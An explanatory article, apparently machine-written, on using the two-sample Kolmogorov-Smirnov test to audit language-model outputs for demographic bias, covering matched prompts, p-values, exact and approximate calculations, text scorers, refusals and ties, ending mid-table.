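# Using Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests to compare language-model outputs across demographic groups

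## Why compare distributions of model outputs between groups

The two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test checks whether two sets of numbers could have come from the same distribution. Auditors of large language models apply it to numbers taken from a model's outputs, such as a recommended salary or the length of a reply. They collect these numbers for prompts that mention one demographic group and for prompts that mention another, then test whether the two sets differ. If they do, some auditors conclude that the model is biased.

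In *Towards Equitable AI*, Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025) had ChatGPT write 1,700 advertising slogans for a savings product, about 100 for each of 17 target audiences, including "a female individual", divorced people and people with a PhD. They counted words from four lists, including one of empowerment words and one of financial terms, and used the KS test to compare each audience's counts with those for slogans aimed at "any individual". Yilmaz and Ashqar found that the distributions differed and reported bias. Getting from that test result to a conclusion of bias takes several steps, and any of them can fail.

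### One prompt, many answers

A language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the software should always pick the most likely piece, but some variation can remain. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, used that setting and still found that two of the services they queried added randomness they could not control.

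Each answer a language model gives is a single random draw from a distribution of possible answers to the prompt. As Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) explain in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, comparing one answer from before and one from after changing the name in a prompt is therefore weak evidence of bias, because the two can differ even when the name had no effect.

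For example, in *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI researchers Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave ChatGPT the request "suggest 5 simple projects for ece", where "ece" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. They varied only the user's name in the chatbot's memory, which was either Ashley or Anthony. The answers split 48 to 52 between the two meanings with one name and 5 to 95 with the other. When the researchers changed "5" to "some", the split was 5 to 95 for both names.

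An auditor has to sample repeatedly for each name to tell these two situations apart. If the auditor drew just one answer per name, the two answers to the first wording, where the name matters a great deal, would follow the same reading about half the time, and the auditor would see no difference. The two answers to the second wording, where the name has no effect, would still disagree in 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 of cases, or nearly one in ten.

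### Changing the name and nothing else

The design of these audits comes from labour economics. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. For most advertisements they picked two stronger and two weaker résumés, then randomly gave one résumé in each pair a distinctively White name and the other a distinctively African-American name. Résumés with White names received callbacks 9.65 percent of the time and those with African-American names 6.45 percent, with 2,435 résumés in each group. Because they had assigned the names at random, the quality of the applicants could not explain the gap.

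Hardly any of this was visible in a single employer's responses. Employers treated the applicants equally for about 88 percent of the advertisements, mostly by calling none of them. They favoured the White names in 8.4 percent of cases and the African-American names in 3.5 percent. The discrimination appeared in the responses as a whole, much as the effect of "Ashley" does.

In the language-model version, a prompt replaces the résumé. Matched prompts are identical except for the demographic cue, which is a name, pronoun or stated identity that signals a group. An auditor can also give the same case to the same model many times, which an economist cannot do with an employer. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) wrote 42 prompt templates asking for a number, such as an opening salary offer or a price to bid for a used car, filled each with 40 names, and ran every combination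 100 times, producing 168,000 answers. The advice tended to disadvantage names common among Black people and women, and Black women's names most of all.

Auditors disagree about whether to signal a person's group with a name or state it outright. A name can also suggest social class or nationality, and a model might be reacting to those instead of race or gender. *JobFair* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore avoided names and added the line "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female" to 300 real résumés from which it had removed all other signs of gender. Salinas and colleagues chose names. They point out that GPT-4 often refuses to answer when a prompt states someone's race, so an audit with stated identities may measure the developer's safeguards and miss what the model does when a name doesn't trigger them. Both concerns seem sound, so a result holds for the cue the auditor used and may not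 apply to another.

It also matters whose group the cue describes, because this can affect who gains and who loses. In the car-buying prompt of Salinas and colleagues, the name belongs to the seller, while the user asking for advice is anonymous. GPT-4 suggested lower opening bids when the seller had a name common among Black Americans, which could save the user money at the seller's expense. Eloundou and colleagues call fairness towards people the text is about "third-person" fairness, and fairness towards the user "first-person" fairness. In their "ece" prompt, Ashley is the user. The slogans don't fit neatly into either category, because the group is the audience for the advertisement, while the user is presumably a marketer.

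### Two groups with the same average

Many audits compare averages, and for callbacks that is enough: a callback either happens or it does not, so the rate describes the whole distribution. Salary offers can differ in ways that an average hides. Suppose a model makes 100 offers for each of two groups, spread evenly over five amounts:

| | Offers, 20 at each amount | Mean | Offers below $75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
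| Group A | $78,000, $79,000, $80,000, $81,000, $82,000 | $80,000 | 0% |
| Group B | $60,000, $70,000, $80,000, $90,000, $100,000 | $80,000 | 40% |

A comparison of means finds no difference between the groups here, even though an applicant from group B has a 40 percent chance of an offer below $75,000 and an applicant from group A has no chance of one. The KS test detects this kind of difference because it compares the share of each group's offers at or below every amount. Its statistic, D, is the largest gap between those shares.

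Wang and colleagues distinguish level bias, a difference in average outcomes, from spread bias, a difference in their variance. They consider level bias more serious because it consistently disadvantages one group, whereas a wider spread means more risk, which some applicants might even prefer. In their data, seven of ten models showed level bias against men in at least one industry, and none showed spread bias. This is some evidence that unequal spread is rare in practice, but they had first converted the scores into ranks from 1 to 3 among the versions of each résumé, which discards most of the information about how far apart the scores were. The better reason to compare whole distributions is that an auditor seldom knows beforehand where a difference will appear.

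### What a significance test can tell an auditor

Any two samples of random answers will differ somewhat, so the auditor needs to know how large a difference chance alone would produce. For example, a very small audit might collect four salary offers for each of two names, with no two offers equal and all four offers for one name above all four for the other. The null hypothesis, the claim being tested, is that both groups' offers come from the same distribution. If that is true and the offers are independent, all 70 ways of dividing the eight offers into two sets of four are equally likely. In two of them, one name gets the four highest offers, so the probability of complete separation is 2/70, or about 0.029. This is the p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

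The auditor rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a threshold called the significance level. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that the researcher should fix this threshold as part of the study's design, before seeing the data. Navarro and Foxcroft's textbook lists 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001 as the conventional choices. With the eight salary offers, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis at 0.05 but not at 0.01.

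A false positive occurs when a test rejects a true null hypothesis, and the significance level limits how often this happens over many valid tests. A false negative occurs when a test fails to reject even though a difference exists, and its rate has no automatic limit. A test's power is the probability that it rejects when a difference of a given size exists. In the small audit, with four offers per name, even complete separation would not be significant at the 0.01 level, so the test would have zero power however unequally the model treated the names.

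A p-value of 0.029 does not mean there is a 2.9 percent chance that the model treats the two names alike, because the calculation already assumes equal treatment. Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) included this point among the six principles in *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, published on behalf of the American Statistical Association, and remarked that nothing in the statement was new. Yet *You've Changed* (2025), which applies the KS test to features of generated text to detect changes to a model, still describes the test's output as the probability that the null hypothesis holds. In *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026) reviewed 55 studies of how people read such results, with more than 15,000 participants, and found misunderstandings in every kind of group, including people with substantial statistical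 training.

The probability that a rejection is false can be much higher than the significance level. Suppose 1,000 different models are audited, each at a significance level of 0.05 and with 80 percent power. If 900 of them treat the groups alike, the tests will falsely reject equal treatment for about 45 of those and correctly reject it for about 80 of the other 100, so 36 percent of the 125 rejections will be false. If only 500 treat the groups alike, there will be about 25 false rejections and 400 correct ones, and the false share drops to 6 percent. The tests are the same in both cases, but the false share also depends on how common equal treatment is among the models, which a p-value does not measure.

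### From "the distributions differ" to "the model is biased"

Suppose, then, that a KS test has rejected the null hypothesis for some feature, meaning a number computed from one model output, such as the count of empowerment words in a slogan. To get from there to a verdict of bias, an auditor needs five premises:

1. The observations are independent of one another.
2. The difference is large enough to matter.
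3. The difference is not a product of running many tests.
4. The feature measures something relevant to how the groups fare.
5. The difference is unjustified.

Therefore the model is biased.

Published audits usually leave some of their assumptions unstated. A general reason to state them, given by Greenland and colleagues, is that a p-value depends on every assumption behind the calculation, including assumptions about how the researcher collected the data and chose which results to present. A small p-value does not show which assumption is wrong.

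A program can produce any number of outputs from a few names and templates, but those outputs may not be independent. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses about two billion data points and averages the scores for each entity before any testing, so the sample size is the number of entities, not the number of model calls. Bertrand and Mullainathan had a milder form of the same problem, because each employer received several résumés and each first name appeared on many. Their result stayed significant when they allowed for correlation within employers or within first names.

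The second premise is separate because statistical significance doesn't measure the size of an effect. Wasserstein and Lazar note that any effect, however tiny, can produce a small p-value with enough data. An auditor can guard against this by deciding in advance how small an effect would count as negligible. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) used Chilean surnames to audit eight models and set this limit in advance at a tenth of a standard deviation.

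The audit by Vohra and Ravikiran shows how much can depend on the third premise. They asked five models to judge job applications, credit files and emergency patients that differed only in the name. The models rated Black-sounding names 0.047 points higher than White-sounding ones on a five-point scale (95 percent confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). Taken alone, this difference would be significant. But they had planned 36 such comparisons, and none remained significant after they corrected for that number.

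The fourth premise can fail when a feature measures what a model associates with a group but the auditor's claim is about how the model treats that group. In Abdullah X's audit, seven of the eight models associated elite surnames with high status more strongly than common surnames when forced to guess, but the effect of elite surnames on decisions was negligible in five models.

The fifth premise is a judgement about fairness. Yilmaz and Ashqar include that judgement in their definition of bias, a preference that is "seen as unfair or unjustified", but their KS tests check only whether the word counts differ. Salinas and colleagues are more cautious about the disparities they found. They write that whether these amount to unlawful disparate impact depends on whether they are justified, which has to be examined case by case.

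## How the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test works

The test reduces two sets of feature values to one number, D, and compares it with the values that chance would produce if the group made no difference. Andrey Kolmogorov published a test of one sample against a fully specified distribution in 1933, and Nikolai Smirnov extended it to two samples in 1939.

### Two step curves and the gap between them

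Suppose an auditor has n outputs for group A and m outputs for group B, with one feature value for each. The empirical distribution function of group A, F(x), is the share of group A's values that are at or below x. G(x) is the same share for group B. Plotted against x, each function is a staircase that climbs from 0 to 1, with a step at every observed value. The KS statistic is the largest vertical gap between the two staircases:

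D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

Neither staircase changes between observed values, so it is enough to check the gap at each of those. For example, a scorer might rate the warmth of ten replies from 0 to 1, giving 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for group A and 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 for group B:

| x | Group | F(x) | G(x) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | B | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
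| 0.3 | A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.4 | A | 0.6 | 0.2 | **0.4** |
| 0.5 | B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | A | 0.8 | 0.4 | **0.4** |
| 0.7 | B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | A | 1.0 | 0.6 | **0.4** |
| 0.9 | B | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |

D is 0.4. The gap first reaches that size at a score of 0.4, where three of group A's five replies are at or below that score but only one of group B's is.

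### Counting orderings to get a p-value

To judge whether a D of 0.4 is large, we can list the group of each reply in order of score, which gives A B A A B A B A B B. D depends only on this order, because F rises by a fifth at every A and G rises by a fifth at every B. If the null hypothesis is true, the replies are independent, and no two scores are equal, then all 252 possible orderings of five As and five Bs are equally likely. The same reasoning applied to the eight salary offers, which had 70 possible orderings.

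The p-value is the share of the 252 orderings that give a gap of 0.4 or more, and it is easier to count the orderings that give a smaller gap. The gap stays below 0.4 only if the number of As and the number of Bs never differ by more than one, reading from left to right. This means each of the five successive pairs of letters contains one A and one B, in either order, which gives 2⁵ = 32 orderings. The other 220 have a gap of at least 0.4, so p = 220/252, or about 0.87. An auditor should therefore expect a gap this large from five replies per group when the model treats the groups identically.

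With samples of five, D can take only five values:

| D | Orderings with a gap at least this large | Exact p | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 252 | 1.00 | above 1 |
| 0.4 | 220 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 0.6 | 90 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 20 | 0.079 | 0.082 |
| 1.0 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.013 |

The last column uses the large-sample formula explained below. At a significance level of 0.05, the test rejects the null hypothesis only if D = 1, which requires every score in one group to be above every score in the other.

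For two samples of equal size n without ties, there is an exact formula, which Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, credit to Gnedenko and Korolyuk. Let k = nD, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b things from a. Then

p = 2 × [C(2n, n+k) − C(2n, n+2k) + C(2n, n+3k) − …] / C(2n, n)

where the sum stops once n plus the multiple of k exceeds 2n. In the example, n = 5 and k = 2, so p = 2 × (120 − 10)/252, which is 220/252 again.

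The first term comes from a reflection argument that Hodges (1958) calls classical in *The significance probability of the Smirnov two-sample test*. Each ordering can be treated as a walk that starts at zero, goes up one step for each A and down one for each B, and finishes at zero. F exceeds G by k/n somewhere if the walk reaches height k. Reversing every step after the walk first reaches that height gives a new walk that finishes at 2k, and every walk that finishes at 2k comes from exactly one of the originals. A walk of 2n steps finishing at 2k has n + k steps up, so there are C(2n, n+k) of them. Doubling this number adds the orderings in which G exceeds F by k/n. Some orderings do both, and the remaining terms correct for counting those twice. In the example, 120 orderings reach the gap with A's curve on top, 120 reach it with B's on top, and 20 do both.

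Samples of unequal size need a different calculation, which Hodges also describes. Each ordering corresponds to a route across a grid, with one step right for each A and one step up for each B. The number of routes to a point is the sum of the numbers for the point to its left and the point below it, except that a point where the gap has reached the observed D counts as zero. The number at the far corner is the number of orderings whose gap stays below the observed D. Two samples of 100 have about 9 × 10⁵⁸ orderings, but this method needs only about 10,000 additions. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values…*, rewrote the calculation to track the share of routes that have already reached the observed D. This avoids subtracting a number very close to 1 from 1, which loses accuracy when the p-value is tiny.

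### Why the shape of the data does not matter

These calculations used only the order of the scores. If ties are impossible, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis is therefore the same whether a feature's distribution is bell-shaped, has a long tail or has two separate peaks. An auditor can test recommended salaries without first knowing the shape of their distribution.

For the same reason, D and its p-value stay the same if the auditor converts dollars into thousands of dollars or replaces salaries with their logarithms. Taking logarithms can, however, change the result of comparing means. The two groups of salary offers in the earlier table both averaged $80,000, but group B's offers have a lower average logarithm, so an auditor comparing means would find a difference only on the log scale.

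The test statistic, D, does not measure how far apart the two groups' values are. If a model offered everyone in group B between $80,000 and $80,100 and everyone in group A between $80,101 and $80,200, D would be 1, the same as if group A's offers were twice as high as group B's. An auditor should also report the difference in dollars.

### The approximation for larger samples

Smirnov showed that as both samples grow, the distribution of D under the null hypothesis, multiplied by √(nm/(n+m)), approaches a fixed curve. The formula for that curve is an infinite series, but its first term is nearly all of it when p is small. Wei and Dudley's figures show that dropping the rest changes a p-value of 0.05 by less than one millionth. This leaves

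p ≈ 2 · exp(−2D²nm/(n+m))

Setting p to 0.05 and solving for D gives the usual threshold. The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level if

D > 1.358 · √((n+m)/(nm))

With 100 outputs per group, the threshold is 0.192 and D moves in steps of 0.01, so the test rejects only when D is at least 0.20. A D of 0.20 has an exact p-value of 0.036 and an approximate p-value of 0.037.

The approximation is less reliable when the samples differ in size. Hodges compared it with exact values for small samples and found errors of 9 and 23 percent with 12 observations in each group. Adding one observation to one of the groups raised the errors to between 38 and 180 percent. He warned against assuming that more data always improves a large-sample approximation. The errors shrink with larger samples but don't disappear. Wei and Dudley found that the approximate p-value was at least 5 percent too high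 for every pair of unequal sizes from 101 to 200, which makes an auditor less likely to reject the null hypothesis. When the samples are the same size, the approximate p-value can be slightly too low, as it is for D = 0.6 in the table above.

An auditor can avoid the approximation with a permutation test, which reshuffles the group labels many times and recomputes D each time. The count of 252 orderings was a permutation test that went through every possible reshuffle. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) describes Smirnov's threshold as potentially poor for finite samples and the permutation version as exact.

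Software packages use different rules to choose between the two calculations, and auditors don't always report which one they used. In the Python library SciPy, *ks_2samp* attempts an exact p-value whenever both samples have fewer than 10,000 values. The equivalent function in R, *ks.test*, does so by default only if the product of the two sample sizes is less than 10,000, according to the R Documentation. R therefore uses the approximation for two samples of 100, though the choice hardly matters for equal samples of that size.

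### Recovering D from a published p-value

Audits often report p-values without D, which leaves a reader unable to tell how far apart the distributions were. Rearranging the approximation recovers it:

D ≈ √(ln(2/p) · (n+m)/(2nm))

For samples of equal size n, the formula for D simplifies to √(ln(2/p)/n). A SciPy example can be used to check the approximation. It has samples of 100 and 110, D = 0.545 and an exact p-value of 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. Calculating p from D with the approximation gives a value about eight times too large. Calculating D from the exact p-value is much more accurate, giving 0.563, because the logarithm shrinks the error.

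Yilmaz and Ashqar's slogan audit had about 100 slogans for each audience, so a p-value of 0.05 corresponds to a D of about 0.19, and a p-value of 0.001 to a D of about 0.28. If the largest gap were at zero words, a D of 0.28 would mean that the share of slogans containing at least one word from the list was 28 percentage points higher for one audience than for the other. These conversions are rougher for word counts than for salaries, because many slogans have the same count. With 10,000 slogans per audience, a p-value of 0.001 would correspond to a D of only 0.028.

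A result reported as "p < 0.001" gives only a minimum for D. Converting p to D also requires the p-value before any correction for multiple tests and the sample size used in the test.

The D obtained this way describes the samples. In *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions*, Underwood and Paillusson (2024) treat it as an estimate of the distance between the underlying distributions, which is the value an auditor would get from unlimited outputs. Because D can't be negative, chance pushes it above zero even when the groups are alike. With 100 outputs per group and no true difference, D will be 0.12 or more nearly half the time.

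Underwood and Paillusson derived an inequality that limits how far the sample D can be from the true distance. With 100 outputs per group, the two are within about 0.23 of each other at least 95 percent of the time. An observed D of 0.28 is therefore compatible with a true distance anywhere from 0.05 to 0.51. They suspect a tighter limit is possible, so the real uncertainty may be smaller.

### Which group scores lower

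D has no sign, so a large value does not show which group has the higher scores. The one-sided versions of the test measure each direction separately. D⁺ is the largest amount by which F exceeds G, D⁻ is the largest amount by which G exceeds F, and D is the larger of the two. In the warmth example, D⁺ is 0.4 and D⁻ is 0, because group A's curve is never below group B's. A higher curve means lower scores, because a larger share of the group's scores is at or below any given point.

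An auditor who predicted in advance that group A would get colder replies could test D⁺ alone. For samples of equal size n, the exact p-value is C(2n, n+k)/C(2n, n), which is 120/252 or 0.48 here. In large samples it is approximately exp(−2(D⁺)²nm/(n+m)), by the limit given under *Smirnov test* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics. This is half the two-sided approximation for a gap of the same size. The auditor must choose the direction before seeing the data, because choosing the larger gap afterwards roughly doubles the rate of false positives.

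It is easy to run the wrong one-sided test. In SciPy and R, the option "greater" refers to the height of the first group's cumulative distribution curve, so it tests whether the first group's values are *smaller*. According to the R Documentation, this is the opposite of how the same option works in R's t-test. An auditor who wants to know whether men receive higher salary offers than women, and enters the men's offers first, needs the option "less".

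Hodges describes the one-sided test as suitable for finding out whether a treatment gives larger values at *some* quantile, meaning some point in the distribution, so the values could still be smaller elsewhere when the test rejects. This happens with the salary offers that have equal averages. At $70,000, group B's curve is 0.4 above group A's, because 40 percent of group B's offers are at or below that amount and none of group A's are. At $82,000, group A's curve is 0.4 above group B's, because all of group A's offers are at or below that amount and 40 percent of group B's are higher. With 100 offers per group, both one-sided tests would reject with very small p-values. An auditor who ran only one of them might report that the model underpays group B, or the reverse, depending on which test it was.

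Reporting both gaps prevents this mistake. The statistics program Stata prints them by default, next to the combined D. SciPy instead reports the sign of the largest gap and the value at which it occurs, which shows the auditor where in the distribution to look.

### The largest gap in pass rates

If someone uses the feature to make a yes-or-no decision, passing everyone with a value above some cut-off, D is the largest difference in pass rates between the two groups that any cut-off could produce. At a cut-off of x, the pass rate is 1 − F(x) for group A and 1 − G(x) for group B, so the difference between them is the gap between the curves at x.

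In the warmth example, two of group A's five replies and four of group B's pass at a cut-off of 0.4, a difference of 40 percentage points. At a cut-off of 0.2, four from each group pass, so there is no difference. If the cut-off for a decision is known, the pass rates at that point are more informative than D. If the cut-off is unknown or will vary between users, D gives the largest difference in pass rates that any cut-off could produce for the outputs in the sample.

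This limit applies to a single cut-off. A rule with both a minimum and a maximum can produce a gap of up to D⁺ + D⁻. In the salary example, an employer who rejected every recommendation outside $75,000 to $85,000 would keep all of group A's but only 20 percent of group B's, a gap of 80 percentage points, even though D is 0.4.

### Demographic parity

Researchers who build predictive models use the same distance to define fairness. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires a model's predictions to be independent of a protected attribute, such as race or gender. For yes-or-no predictions, this means equal pass rates across groups. *Fair Regression* (Agarwal, Dudík and Wu, 2019) extended the definition to numerical scores, such as an estimated risk of loan default, because decision-makers often resist tools that give them a yes or no and prefer a score that leaves the decision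 to them.

Their definition requires each group's pass rate to equal the overall pass rate at every cut-off. Any yes-or-no rule that applies one cut-off to such a score therefore satisfies demographic parity too. Because exact equality may reduce accuracy too much, they allow each group a margin and measure its departure from parity as the KS distance between its scores and everyone's.

The D in an audit compares one group with another, while a fair-regression paper may instead compare each group with the whole population. If the population consists of groups A and B, and A makes up a share w of it, A's distance from the whole population is (1 − w) times its distance from B. When the D between the groups is 0.4 and they are equal in size, each is 0.2 away from the whole. If A is 90 percent of the population, A is only 0.04 away and B is 0.36 away. A reader comparing an audit with a fair-regression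 paper therefore needs to check which distance each one reports.

Agarwal and colleagues tested their method on data about incomes, law students' grades and crime rates, enforcing parity at 40 cut-offs. It greatly reduced the disparities without much loss of accuracy overall, although the loss was larger for the crime data. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Regression under Demographic Parity*, define parity as a KS distance of exactly zero between the groups and avoid the fixed list of cut-offs. They predict the outcome for each person, convert the prediction to a rank within that person's group, then turn the ranks back into predictions using one scale for both groups. Someone at the 70th percentile gets the same final prediction in either group, so the two distributions match.

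The choice of distance affects what counts as unfair. According to *Auditing and Enforcing Conditional Fairness via Optimal Transport* (2024), most earlier work measured departures from demographic parity by the difference or ratio of the groups' average predictions, whereas minimising the KS distance in some sense requires fairness across the whole range of scores. The salary offers with equal averages are perfectly fair when judged by their averages but far from fair when judged by the KS distance.

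D can also miss a disparity that a ratio would show. US guidelines on employee selection contain a "four-fifths rule", which Agarwal and colleagues cite as one reason for interest in demographic parity. The rule checks whether any group's selection rate is below 80 percent of the highest group's rate. If a very strict cut-off passes 2 percent of one group and 1 percent of the other, the rates differ by only 0.01, but the second is half the first. A small D therefore does not guarantee that a highly selective decision would satisfy the rule.

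In fair regression, the people in the two groups usually differ in other ways too, so a gap between their scores may partly reflect differences in qualifications or income. Matched prompts rule out these differences.

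## Turning text into numbers the test can compare

The KS test needs one number for each output. Some prompts call for a number, such as a salary. For the rest, the auditor needs a scorer, which is a program, dictionary or model that turns a text into a feature value. The test compares only those values, so it cannot detect differences that the scorer ignores. If the scorer makes an error more often for one group, that error can affect D.

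### What each kind of feature leaves out

Word count is the simplest feature. It shows that one group gets longer replies, but the extra words could be useful advice or warnings.

Readability formulas combine a few counts. The Flesch Reading Ease score is

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

and a higher score means easier text. The formula takes no account of meaning, so a plainly worded rejection and a plainly worded job offer can get the same score.

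Dictionary methods count words from a fixed list. One widely used program, Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), has about 6,400 entries and turns the counts into scores with names such as "Authentic" and "Clout". These names are broader than what the counts measure. *You've Changed* explains that the Clout score came from research on how people of different status write to each other, which found that higher-status writers used "I" less and "we" and "you" more. If a model writes a cover letter for Emily and it gets a high Clout score, the letter has that mix of pronouns, but this doesn't show that the model treats Emily as a person of high status.

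Sentiment scores measure how positive or negative a text is, using either a dictionary or a trained classifier. They cannot separate a model's attitude to a group from the subject it is writing about. In *From Minds to Models*, Guidetti and Ryan (2026) gave three versions of ChatGPT 14 prompts, such as a request to describe a successful entrepreneur. They used each prompt once without mentioning race and once for each of eight racial categories. On a scale from −1 to 1, answers about Europeans averaged 0.60 and answers about Indigenous Australians 0.28. But an answer about an Indigenous Australian leader is likely to mention colonisation and dispossession, which lowers the score however respectful the answer is. Guidetti and Ryan therefore conclude that their results can't show that ChatGPT evaluates the groups differently. The evidence for any difference was also weak, since an analysis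 of the scores across the nine conditions gave a p-value of 0.042 and the same analysis on ranks gave 0.145.

Toxicity classifiers have a similar weakness. They may give a high score to a text that quotes an insult to condemn it, and they give a low score to a polite reply that steers a qualified applicant towards a junior post.

The computer scientist Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, argues that sentiment and toxicity scores miss how forcefully a text tries to persuade. She had three models write messages about energy policy for men, women and four age groups, and scored each message with an index that adds three parts:

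- (high-agency verbs − low-agency verbs) / (high-agency verbs + low-agency verbs)
- (certain words such as "must" − hedges such as "might") / (certain words + hedges)
- 0.1 × the number of commands

A message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, two certain words, no hedges and one command scores 0.5 + 1 + 0.1 = 1.6. A message with one of each scores 0 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.1. Both could be equally cheerful, so a sentiment score might not distinguish them. Islam found that messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people had more warmth and hedging. However, the index can't distinguish one "must" from ten when a message has no hedges. If a message has no certain words or hedges, the second fraction is 0/0, so the auditor has to decide what to record.

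Ratings and recommended sums need only a program that finds the number in the answer. They are also closer to the decisions that affect people, but each covers only the decision in the prompt. In *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026) gave seven models, all released by early 2024, the same 120 résumés under different names or pronouns. They asked each model to rate the candidate from 1 to 10, say whether it would hire them, and name a salary. Across all the models, women were about 14 percent more likely than men to be hired, and their ratings were generally higher. Yet five of the seven models recommended lower average pay for women. An audit of only hiring or only salaries would have missed that the bias favored women in one and men in the other.

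An auditor also needs to adjust salaries for different jobs before pooling them. Suppose a model offers every man exactly $1,000 more than every woman with the same résumé, and the 120 résumés have pay levels more than $1,000 apart. In the pooled salaries, the two curves are never more than one résumé apart, so D is 1/120, or about 0.008. If the auditor first subtracts the average offer for each résumé, every woman's offer becomes −$500 and every man's becomes +$500, so D is 1. Gerszberg and colleagues made a similar adjustment, subtracting each résumé's average and dividing by a measure of its spread before running the KS test.

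### When the scorer creates the difference

With matched prompts, the demographic cue often reappears in the output. A model writing a reference for Alexander will probably use his name and "he". If those words affect the score, the two groups can have different scores even when the texts are otherwise identical.

This can happen with simple scorers. "Alexander" has four syllables and "Grace" has one, so in a 100-word reply that uses the name twice, changing Grace to Alexander adds six syllables and lowers the Flesch score by about five points. It also raises the count of long words. With a sentiment dictionary that lists "grace" as a positive word, Grace's reply would get a more positive score. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, is likely to be higher for a text with a rare name.

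Trained classifiers can learn biases. Some toxicity classifiers flag African-American English more often than other English, and some sentiment classifiers wrongly rate statements about people with disabilities as negative.

A small error of this kind can produce a convincing test result. Suppose a model treats two groups identically and the true sentiment scores are spread evenly between 0.60 and 0.80. If the scorer subtracts 0.05 from any output that uses "she" instead of "he", one group's curve shifts left by a quarter of its width and D is about 0.25. With 100 outputs per group, the p-value is about 0.004. The test correctly detects a difference in the scores, but the scorer caused it.

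To check for this, an auditor can mask the cue by replacing every name with the same placeholder and every "he" or "she" with the same neutral pronoun, then score the texts again and recompute D. If the gap stays about the same, the masked words did not cause it.

If the gap disappears, the scorer may have reacted to the words, or the model may have used them more often for one group, which is a real difference in its behaviour. To tell these apart, the auditor takes a fixed set of outputs, swaps the names and pronouns in each one, and compares the scores before and after. Because the rest of the text stays the same, any change in score comes from the scorer.

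Masking cannot remove every sign of a group. Words such as "waitress" or "motherhood" may remain, and they may also affect the score. Deleting them all would be a mistake, because the audit should detect when a model mentions motherhood only in women's references.

### Refused and unreadable answers

Models sometimes refuse to answer, or give an answer that the auditor's program can't read, such as a salary range where it expects one figure. If this happens equally often for both groups and doesn't depend on what the answer would have been, leaving out these responses only makes the samples smaller. Otherwise, leaving them out can change or even reverse the result.

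Suppose an auditor asks for 100 salary offers for each of two groups and gets these answers:

| Answer | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 30 |
| $60,000 | 50 | 20 |
| $80,000 | 50 | 50 |

If the auditor drops the refusals, 50 percent of group A's offers are at the lower salary, compared with 29 percent (20 out of 70) of group B's. D is 0.21 and the model appears to favour group B. If the auditor treats a refusal as worse than any offer, D is 0.30 and the model appears to favour group A. The KS test uses only the order of the values, so any number below $60,000 can stand for a refusal.

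Asking again until the model answers does not solve the problem. If each attempt is independent, the final answers have the same distribution as the ones left after dropping refusals, so about 29 of group B's 100 offers would still be at the lower salary. Because the sample is now full-sized, the same bias looks more significant, and the data contain no record of the refusals. Gerszberg and colleagues used this method for both blocked prompts and answers their program could not read. In a study like theirs, it has the advantage of giving every résumé the same weight for each gender, whereas dropping answers could leave one gender with fewer of the well-paid jobs.

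Google's content filter blocked one healthcare résumé, so they tested the Gemini model on 119 résumés instead of 120. Since that résumé was missing for every name, its absence can't explain a gap between men and women.

The safest approach is to record every refusal and compare refusal rates as a separate feature. This matters most when prompts state a person's race, since Salinas and colleagues found that GPT-4 often refused to answer those prompts. An auditor can also recompute D with the missing answers placed at the bottom of the scale, and again with them at the top. If the conclusion changes, it depends on the missing answers.

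R's KS test leaves out missing values without a warning, according to the R Documentation, so an auditor may not notice them. By default, SciPy returns no valid result if any value is missing, which forces the auditor to decide how to handle the missing values.

### Ties

A tie occurs when two or more outputs have the same feature value. The p-value formulas given earlier assume there are no ties, but features of text often have many. Most short texts contain zero, one or two words from any given list, and ratings from 1 to 10 have only ten possible values. Guidetti and Ryan recorded every neutral answer as 0. Models also often produce round numbers, so salary offers tend to cluster at figures such as $80,000.

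The problem is easiest to see with a yes-or-no feature, such as whether a reply mentions salary negotiation. If "no" is 0 and "yes" is 1, the two curves can differ only at 0, where each shows the share of replies without a mention. D is then just the difference between two proportions. Suppose 10 of 100 replies for one group mention negotiation and 22 of 100 for the other, so that D is 0.12. Three methods give very different p-values:

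| Method | p-value |
|---|---|
| Standard KS formula | 0.47 |
| Permutation test on D | 0.033 |
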